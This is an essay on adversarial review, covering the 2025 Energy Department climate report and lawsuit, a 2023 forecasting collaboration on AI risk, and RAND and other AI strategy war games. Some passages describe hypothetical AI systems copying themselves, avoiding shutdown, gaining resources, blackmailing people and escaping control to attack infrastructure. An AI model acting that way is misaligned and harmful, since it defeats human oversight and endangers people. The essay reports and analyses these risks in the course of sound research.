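Steven Koonin, a physicist who had been the Energy Department's undersecretary for science under President Obama, set out the plan in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2017. *A ‘Red Team’ Exercise Would Strengthen Climate Science* (Curry, 2017) reprinted and endorsed his article. Koonin wanted a red team of scientists to criticise a published assessment, such as the US government's National Climate Assessment, and a blue team to rebut the criticism. They would exchange documents until they had little new to say. A commission would then hold hearings to identify where the teams agreed, where they disagreed, and what might settle the disagreements. He wanted the teams to include opinionated scientists, the commission's chairs to come from outside climate science, and the whole process to be public.

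Koonin argued that official summaries "necessarily conceal judgment calls and debates", which leaves the public with slogans about settled science or a hoax. His example was a statement in the 2014 National Climate Assessment that North Atlantic hurricanes had become stronger and more frequent since the early 1980s. He accepted this as literally correct but called it misleading, because the assessment didn't mention comparable decreases in the decades before 1980. He thought a red team would have caught the omission.

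Finding a judge was harder. Judith Curry, a climate scientist, thought asking the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would be pointless because she considered them biased. She suggested the National Security Agency, which had experience with red teams and no obvious stake in the climate debate. In a comment on her post, a reader asked how anyone would choose the teams and assess the outcome, and whether ordinary science had already done what the teams would do.

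Many climate scientists dismissed the idea. Majkut (2017), in *Can a Red Team Exercise Exorcise the Climate Debate?*, thought they should welcome a properly run exercise as an opportunity. Some supporters had Team B in mind, a less reassuring model. The conservative blog Power Line (2017) titled its post on the proposal "Climate: Time for Team B". Scott Pruitt, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), considered a televised debate, but the White House stopped him.

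### Five authors and seven weeks

The 2025 review grew out of the EPA's move to reconsider its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" obliged the agency to regulate emissions from vehicles and supported its other climate rules. The EPA announced the reconsideration in March 2025, before the review group existed.

Travis Fisher, the economist who coordinated the work, wrote in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Wright chose the authors himself. Besides Koonin and Curry, Wright picked John Christy and Roy Spencer, atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. The five became the Climate Working Group.

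Their instructions appear in emails that the Environmental Defense Fund obtained through a lawsuit. Fisher told them in April that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment decision. He also sent them the passages of the Clean Air Act that mattered most to policymakers. They started on 11 April with a deadline of 30 April. Spencer soon warned that he couldn't finish his ten remaining sections in time. McKitrick complained to Wright, who got the deadline moved to 28 May, and the group finished a day early. The five authors covered climate physics, extreme weather, farming, mortality and economics in less than seven weeks.

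Government scientists reviewed the draft late. The EPA's proposed rule was already circulating among federal agencies on 1 July, two weeks before the date on the draft sent to the department's reviewers. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Newly Disclosed Records Show Trump Administration’s Unlawful Actions* (2026), a selection of the emails made by the other plaintiff in the lawsuit, quotes reviewers who called parts of the draft "misleading" and "cherry picked". One objected that the draft covered very little of the literature since 2020. An official advised the group to keep its edits minimal, and the EPA asked that no changes shift the page numbers. Curry said that several of the reviews were very useful and that the group made fairly minor changes in response.

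### The missed chance to appoint a judge

On 8 July, three weeks before publication, Koonin suggested something close to his 2017 plan. The department could ask the National Academies to review the report, and the two sides could then resolve their differences at a one- or two-day workshop. He thought a committee of five volunteers could do the review quickly and cheaply. Fisher liked the idea, and Curry at first agreed, provided the Academies appointed serious scientists.

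McKitrick talked her out of it. He had clashed with the Academies years before over reconstructions of past temperatures, and he believed they had changed the terms of their inquiry to protect a scientist he had criticised. He expected their president, Marcia McNutt, to decide on the headline first and choose reviewers to match. He wrote that once the Academies controlled the press coverage, the group's objections "will count for naught". Curry then proposed that the department pick the reviewers itself.

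McKitrick's distrust may have been sincere, and a judge can't settle much if one side regards them as an opponent. But the group wanted to avoid any review whose conclusions it couldn't control, even though its own report was about to support a major change in the law. Koonin's original design addressed this problem with independent commission chairs, but the emails don't show anyone trying to recruit them.

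### What the report concluded and how the EPA used it

The department published the report on 29 July 2025, the day the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding. The report accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. *Climate*, a summary on the department's website, lists the report's more contentious conclusions. The report concluded that warming appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to cut emissions could do more harm than good. It also concluded that American historical data did not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts had become more frequent or intense, and that American policies would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate.

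The EPA's proposal cited the report 22 times, by the plaintiffs' count, although the department's *Notice of availability* (2025) described it as a draft and invited comments. In February 2026 the EPA completed the repeal without relying on the report, as NationofChange's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026) recounts. The agency instead based the decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act. One member of the group had anticipated this in April 2025, writing that the lawyers seemed to believe they could "win this fight without the science".

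The repeal was part of a wider retreat from climate regulation. In September 2026 the EPA also revoked most of a rule limiting greenhouse gases from fossil-fuel power stations, and environmental and health groups sued (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*).

### The scientists' replies

The opposing case came after publication, when Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University organised more than 85 scientists, who submitted a reply of over 400 pages by the comment deadline of 2 September. They accused the Department's team of cherry-picking evidence and misrepresenting other people's research. Reviewers for the fact-checking site Science Feedback made the same complaints in *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science*. The critics were also self-selected, so their number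 is weak evidence that they were right, but readers can check each objection.

The National Academies reported on 17 September. They had started their study without a government request, and they examined the endangerment finding itself. They concluded that the evidence of harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute" and had grown stronger since 2009, according to the plaintiffs' statement *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt*. So the department got a review from the Academies anyway, but it had no say in the terms and no workshop where its own authors could respond.

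Fisher objected that the Academies had strayed into policy. "These are matters of public policy, not science alone," he wrote, as quoted in *Fisher on the NASEM Climate Report* (Bradley, 2025). He had a point about the legal decision, since science can't determine how much harm should trigger regulation. But whether the gases cause harm is a scientific question, and the working group's own report gave plenty of policy advice.

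Three of the disputes show what the two sides actually disagreed about.

**Storms and drought.** The group's claims about hurricanes and tornadoes were fairly well supported. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also has low confidence in long-term trends in how often hurricanes occur, and the tornado record is poor. The group's claim about drought was much weaker. The United States as a whole has no simple trend towards drought, partly because much of the east has become wetter. But in 2022 Park Williams and colleagues used tree rings to show that 2000 to 2021 was the driest 22-year period in southwestern North America since at least the year 800. They attributed about 42 per cent of the drying to human-caused climate change. A national average can hide regional drying like this, and the endangerment finding doesn't require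 harm to occur everywhere.

**Heatwaves.** In a May 2025 email McKitrick wrote that Christy's temperature data clearly showed the American climate becoming less extreme, with fewer cold spells and no increase in heatwaves. That is accurate for records that include the 1930s, when drought and damaged farmland made the Dust Bowl summers exceptionally hot. But according to the EPA, heatwaves in large American cities rose from about two a year in the 1960s to six in the 2010s. This later period is more informative about the effect of greenhouse gases, because most of the warming they caused has happened since the 1960s. Koonin had also objected to a choice of start date in 2017, when he criticised the hurricane claim for starting in the 1980s.

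The two sides mostly agreed on how much controlling American vehicle emissions would affect global temperature. American vehicles produce a few per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so controlling them alone would have an effect too small to measure for decades. But the same is true of almost any single source, and if every country treated that as a reason not to act, none would cut emissions. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, finding that emissions from American vehicles made a meaningful contribution to the problem. Climate data could not have settled how large a contribution must be before the government should act, because that is a question of law and values.

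### The authors' defence

Wright wrote in the report's foreword that he had chosen the authors for their rigour and honesty and had "exerted no control over their conclusions". The authors said they had accepted the work on condition that no official would edit it. Fisher argued that consensus assessments leave out dissent and that these scientists had been shouted down for years.

The emails mostly support the claim about editing. Fisher promised to preserve every word, and told the group that he had sent the EPA its table of contents on the understanding that the EPA would not send feedback. Wright said he would publish a full report even if the EPA declined to use it. The group also did not accept every sceptical argument. Spencer was annoyed by other sceptics' enthusiasm for a set of calculations, and pointed out that they agreed with standard climate models about carbon dioxide's direct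 warming effect. Koonin warned his colleagues to let lawyers and policymakers decide whether carbon dioxide is legally a pollutant.

The group was free from editing but not fully independent. Officials didn't need to alter its text, because the department had already chosen the members and the question. The EPA's timetable for the rule set the deadline. The members also knew what the government hoped to do with their answer. One wrote in April that about all he could hope for was to create "reasonable scientific doubt".

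The secrecy is harder to defend. In 2017 Koonin wanted every document published. In 2025, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), he reminded colleagues that emails to department addresses were open to public records requests, and asked Spencer for a private address to use instead of his university one. He later suggested publishing the draft the reviewers had seen, although he worried it might reveal too much about how the group had worked.

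### The lawsuit

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most outside groups that advise the government to have balanced membership and to open their meetings and records to the public. On 12 August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued. In its complaint the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged that Wright had picked all five members for their scepticism and that none of them agreed with the scientific consensus. The department didn't disclose the group's existence until months after the group began work.

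Wright disbanded the group in early September, the day before the government's reply was due, and the government then argued that the case no longer mattered. It also claimed an exemption for groups that meet only to exchange facts or information with officials. William Young (2025), the federal judge in Boston hearing the case, rejected the exemption in *Order* on 17 September because the report plainly gave advice on climate policy. He wrote that calling it a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry". But he refused to issue an emergency order, since the plaintiffs could still challenge any final decision that relied on the report.

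In December the government stopped contesting the merits, although its lawyer told Young he wasn't conceding anything. Young therefore never had to decide whether the group's membership was balanced. Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies with Respect to the Department of Energy* (2026) asked him to cancel the group's creation, order the department to take down the report and bar the members from further government work as a group. Curry had told a reporter that the government had approached the members about writing the next National Climate Assessment, months after Wright had supposedly dissolved the group.

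On 30 January 2026, Young ruled that the group had been an advisory committee subject to the law. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he also found that releasing the records had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information, and he dismissed the claims against the EPA because there was no persuasive evidence for them. The database's summary lists no order to withdraw the report. In March the plaintiffs put more than 100,000 pages of records online. Tan, Waugh and Yoder (2025) list the litigation as ongoing in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, a case summary last updated in February 2026.

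The ruling was about procedure and did not assess the science. It may still have affected the repeal, because it would have made any decision that relied on the report easier to challenge in court. The EPA dropped the report within weeks but could have done so for other reasons, including the scientists' criticisms.

### What a second team and a judge could have changed

A second team would have improved the report. The outside scientists wrote their reply in only five weeks, so an exchange before publication would have delayed the government by perhaps two or three months. The second team would have asked the authors why they gave so much weight to the 1930s, and the authors could have made their critics concede that the evidence on hurricanes was weak. A judge could then have sorted the claims into those that both sides accepted, those that more data might settle and those that were really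 about policy. Instead, officials and the public got two long documents by people who never had to answer each other.

Many climate scientists would still have refused to take part, with some reason, because a public debate between equal teams can suggest that experts are evenly divided when they aren't. A judge could reduce this risk by publishing a finding on each claim, as a court does, instead of leaving an audience to pick a winner. But the judge would need to know enough to follow the argument and be independent enough for both sides to accept the result. Koonin looked for that independence outside climate science, which meant giving up some expertise.

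A better exercise probably wouldn't have saved the endangerment finding. The EPA had announced its intentions before the group first met, and it eventually found a legal argument that didn't depend on the group's science. The officials in charge wanted support for a repeal. If a judge in the exercise had told them the evidence of harm was strong, that would mostly have given them another reason to rely on the legal argument.

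## An adversarial collaboration on AI risk: people who disagree look for the reasons

Twenty-two people who disagreed about the dangers of AI worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023, something the Energy Department's authors and their critics never had to do. They read one another's arguments, talked in pairs and looked for events that might change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, organised the work. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

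This was an adversarial collaboration, so participants did not have to win or recommend a strategy. It is still the closest thing to an experiment on whether structured disagreement about AI safety brings people's views closer together.

### Who took part and what they did

The institute had run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time.

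The collaboration recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament: nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended or approved the concerned participants. The two groups therefore differed in profession and social circle as well as in opinion.

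The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. Both groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative.

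The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. This gave them no reason to feign agreement, but it also couldn't reward accurate forecasts about 2100. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

### Forecasts before and after

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

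| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised them, while the sceptics moved in both directions. But three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the study, that politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The discussions can't have had much effect, but nobody can say exactly how much because the study had no comparison group that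 followed the news without meeting the other side.

The strict definition of catastrophe wasn't the main reason the two groups disagreed. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32 per cent and 1 per cent.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's version of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing.

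Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some complained that the other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Gus, wrote "I doubt we'll sort it out between us" about one central dispute.

Academic adversarial collaborations have a somewhat better record. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part, about 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Scholars can often run a new study together, but nobody in the AI project could produce new evidence about 2100.

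### How the researchers measured a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the staff turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of about 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person should think catastrophe was if the event did not happen.

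The best crux concerned METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasts of two participants, under the aliases Yael and Blake, illustrate the calculation.

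Yael, who was in the concerned group, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 per cent. Yael gave the METR finding a 31.5 per cent chance and would raise the risk to 30.5 per cent if it came. Since the two possible futures have to average out to the present forecast, the risk without the finding must be:

(22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) ÷ 0.685 = 19.4 per cent

So Yael's estimate had a 31.5 per cent chance of rising by 7.6 points and a 68.5 per cent chance of falling by 3.5. The average size of the shift was 4.8 points, but the expected change was zero. It should be zero, because anyone who expects evidence to raise their estimate ought to raise it now.

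Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.20 per cent. Blake gave the METR finding a 15 per cent chance and would go to 0.22 per cent with it or 0.196 per cent without it. The researchers combined the two people's odds of the finding into a single probability of about 22 per cent. The expected disagreement then works out as follows:

| | Probability | Gap between Yael and Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Now | | 22.7 points |
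| METR finds these abilities | 22% | 30.3 points |
| METR does not | 78% | 19.2 points |
| Expected gap in 2030 | | 21.7 points |

Learning the answer to the best question in the study would therefore bring this pair about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger effect, 5.35 per cent of the disagreement, because they use a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Yael and Blake were the median pair on this question, which was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

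Yael's and Blake's estimates would move closer only if nothing alarming happened, because Yael would then become less worried. An alarming result would widen the gap between them in percentage points. The median sceptic would react to such a result more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate of the risk tenfold to 1 per cent, but thought the result had only a 1 per cent chance of occurring.

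Some weakness in the cruxes was unavoidable, because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent. But the median person in both groups would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from several popular topics, such as whether the United States required testing before AI systems were deployed or whether its economy grew by 4 per cent a year.

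Other events would mean opposite things to different people. Ten participants thought explosive economic growth by 2070 would signal more danger, eight thought it would signal less, and four thought it would make no difference. Members of the same camp disagreed about this. Some reasoned that such growth would require very powerful AI, and others that it would show that people could control such AI.

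These numbers are unstable. One question was about two AI disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37 per cent when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17 per cent when they spent about an hour, which was lower than the 25 per cent they had started from. Because there were only 22 people and the effects were small, the ranking of the cruxes matters less than the finding that none of them would close much of the gap.

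### Why the gap remained

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. The groups also gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing.

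| When AI first causes severe harm | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100.)

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never. The sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and governments or companies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up AI research itself. They also thought such a system wouldn't need robots, since it could act through computers and people it paid or blackmailed.

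The groups also disagreed about what goals advanced AI would have. Sceptics argued that hostile goals are a small share of all possible goals, and that deception and violence have serious drawbacks. Concerned participants replied that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and when nobody can interfere, so an AI could be dangerous without being hostile.

Different habits of reasoning lay behind these disputes. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described the sceptics as assuming "default-success". They listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplied the probabilities and got a small number. The concerned group assumed "default-failure" and did the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of conditions makes either outcome look unlikely, so the result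 mostly reflects the assumption that a person started with.

Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. For the sceptics, the most informative event by 2030 would be superforecasters becoming more worried, while for the concerned group it would be a set of well-known alignment researchers becoming less worried. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if those researchers changed their minds.

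Moral disagreement played a smaller part. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Both projects examined what people believe about AI's effects but not which strategy they would choose.

### What has happened to the near-term questions

Most of the cruxes run until 2030. The institute does not appear to have published scores for them, or new forecasts from the same 22 people.

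One question asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. This appears to have happened, although nobody has officially resolved the question. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had released a proof found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Under the study's rules, the question resolves as "yes" only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that people found the key pieces of the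 solution by prompting an AI system.

The median sceptic had given this a 20 per cent chance and the median concerned participant only 10 per cent. Yet both groups had said that it would barely affect their view of the danger. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20 per cent if AI solved such a problem and about 24 per cent if it didn't. The sceptics' was 0.12 per cent if it did and 0.10 per cent if it didn't. Both groups might react more strongly in practice. In 2023 concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several then changed them because politicians were paying attention to AI.

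Another crux was whether AI in 2030 would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* still ranked professional forecasters above individual AI systems and cast doubt on claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also ranked the best humans above AI, but predicted that AI would match them in about six months.

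The METR question stays open until the end of 2030 unless someone reports such a finding first. Its wording may be unclear enough for each side to interpret the result its own way. A reader of the summary posted by the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether a model would only have to keep copies of itself running or would have to break into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

Most of the sceptics were superforecasters who had taken part in the 2022 tournament, which offers more evidence on who forecasts AI well. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard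 in 2025. This counts against the sceptics' expectation of slow progress, but it doesn't show that the concerned group is right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations. Nine months of events had moved both groups in the same direction, which the discussions of 2023 hadn't done.

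Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the next survey, which ran in May and June 2026 and covered catastrophic risk. Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent.

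The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. These figures aren't comparable with those of 2023, because the definition then required extinction or permanent collapse.

The experts compared a world where AI happens to progress slowly with one where it progresses fast. They didn't forecast that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, though someone arguing for pacing might cite the comparison as evidence of that. The two worlds could differ in other ways too. For instance, progress might be slow because powerful AI is hard to build, which would lower the risk even if no government did anything. The 2023 forecasts have the same limitation. Most participants seem to have treated each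 event as a clue to what kind of world they were in, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought the event itself would make people safer.

### Why rival teams would still need a decider

The participants in the 2023 collaboration learned to state one another's arguments but disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. The Solarium teams also refused to merge their cases after weeks of contact. A government that sets up rival teams on AI safety should therefore expect to understand the dispute better, but should not wait for the teams to agree.

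Choosing a strategy may not require the two sides to agree on the probability of catastrophe. Several sceptics considered their own low forecasts alarming. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. That is plausible for modest measures, such as testing models for the abilities in the METR question, but much less plausible for a halt lasting decades, which could delay new medicines for a generation. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent could reasonably reject such a halt, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent could reasonably accept it. The study's evidence suggests that their disagreement would probably last beyond 2030, so an official with the authority to choose a strategy would have to do so while they still disagreed.

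## AI strategy exercises and the laboratories' rival proposals, 2025–2026

No government appears to have run a Solarium-style review of AI strategy, but researchers, officials and students have tried parts of the method on AI. They have role-played crises, competed as rival states and companies, and argued assigned sides of a debate. In late 2026 the leaders of two AI companies published competing proposals for slowing AI development, and critics responded within days.

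### Plans that borrow the Solarium name

In March 2026, US senators Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) and Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) planned a bill to create a commission on federal AI policy. The Pentagon had just told agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, which had refused to remove some limits on military use of its AI. Rundle (2026) reports in *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* that Warner compared the planned commission to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Warner described a forum for starting work on such questions, but Rundle mentions no rival teams. Warner was probably thinking more of the earlier commission's bipartisan membership and success in Congress than of its three task forces. A bill for a commission on AI's economic effects would ask members for consensus recommendations, much as Congress asked the cyber commission for a consensus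 in 2018.

In Britain, Smith and colleagues want to pilot a modern Solarium on one or two policy problems, such as lifelong public health or climate-driven migration. They worry that the method may work less well where people outside government make many of the important decisions. That would be a serious difficulty for AI, since private companies build the most capable models and know the most about them.

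### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run the largest set of AI policy exercises. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, and two published reports cover ten of them. A session lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 people, who don't have to prepare. They usually play the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, then recommend one to the president. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider.

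*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Gregory Smith, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials. One group had only officials, while nine of the 12 people in another were junior analysts. In the scenario's first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, investigators traced the attack to AI agents that had escaped human control and were spreading around the world.

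Participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to mobilise quickly to deter a move against Taiwan, but if an AI had escaped, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Many also wanted a response plan written before any such crisis. The RAND team chose a scenario in which people lose control of AI, so the sessions can't show how likely that is.

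Predd and colleagues ran another scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. Participants first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Then an American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for the government's support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

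Their advice also depended on whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage, and on how much time was left to act. Their estimates of the time left differed partly because they meant different things by AGI. A strategy review could use these findings to decide what its teams must define and defend. In the RAND sessions, by contrast, participants who favoured an understanding with China did not have to turn it into a plan.

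RAND's researchers think the government is more likely to make policy on AGI in response to crises than in advance, so they rehearse crises. They may be right, but their participants found that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible, and wished somebody had planned beforehand. If officials faced the same conflict in a real crisis, they would have to choose a strategy in days, probably with poor information.

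In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd and colleagues instead propose two conditions that any good strategy would have to meet: people must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and rival powers must stay stable enough for anyone to build institutions that protect that control. The two conditions depend on each other and give rival plans a useful common test. The paper doesn't choose between those plans, though, and supporters of an international halt and of a national AI project could both accept the conditions and claim to meet them.

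A Canadian exercise came closer to involving people who advise a real decision-maker. In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise exploring possible futures for AI and security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as a starting point for more detailed planning and recommends that governments start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

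### War games about an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which teams play states and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides where to put its research effort, without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once. Teams can keep some moves secret. They must also manage a budget and their military, diplomatic and cyber power.

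In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Most groups had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the games included someone working or training in AI development or governance, and four groups came from AI companies.

Company teams tended to tell governments that safety was a priority and then often neglected it. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Players stole AI models or technical secrets in most games. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete, but players struggled to trust one another even after making an agreement.

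These patterns bear on several of the disputed strategies. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will deter countries from racing for dominance. The games took place before they published that proposal, so no player was following it, but many players raced and then fought. Supporters of light regulation would also have to explain why real companies would handle safety better than the players did.

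But the games are weak evidence about real governments. The rules start the players in a race, and the facilitators had to judge the effects of moves that the rules didn't cover. The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, which they acknowledge is a problem. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Their conclusions are better treated as hypotheses that a strategy team should have to address.

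The facilitators also noticed that Americans who had played a president from one party found it hard to switch to playing one from the other. People in a strategy review might have similar trouble arguing for an option they don't believe in. This gives some support to Smith, Clayton and Bray's preference for team leaders who believe in the option they argue for.

### A student debate on American strategy

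A debate at the Harvard Kennedy School is the only one of these exercises that assigned people a position on strategy. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, published in March 2026, describes the closed-door event, in which two teams of students argued over whether current US strategy was enough to protect national security. A national security fellow moderated. The organisers defined the strategy in advance by four Trump administration documents: two executive orders, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a military AI strategy of January 2026. The test was whether the strategy could prevent, deter or quickly limit catastrophic harm from AI.

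The team defending the strategy argued that falling behind technologically was the greatest danger. It said the country could not risk waiting for perfect legislation, and that export controls and independent supply chains would help protect its lead. The opposing team answered that winning a race isn't a strategy in itself. It warned that faster development might run short of energy and computing power, and that wider access to specialist knowledge could make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. Both teams agreed that rapid development was crucial and neither argued for stopping it, which narrowed the dispute.

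The students also disagreed about the role of private companies. Some warned that giving AI companies a say in military operations would amount to a veto over commanders, which makers of rifles and artillery don't have. Others thought the military should build the laws of war into its own requirements for AI instead of leaving this to companies.

The debate ended without agreement but gave the participants a more specific idea of what a sufficient strategy would need. They noted that the military strategy assigned particular tasks to named officials, while the Action Plan consisted mostly of recommendations. Congress would have to provide money and legal authority to make the strategy last.

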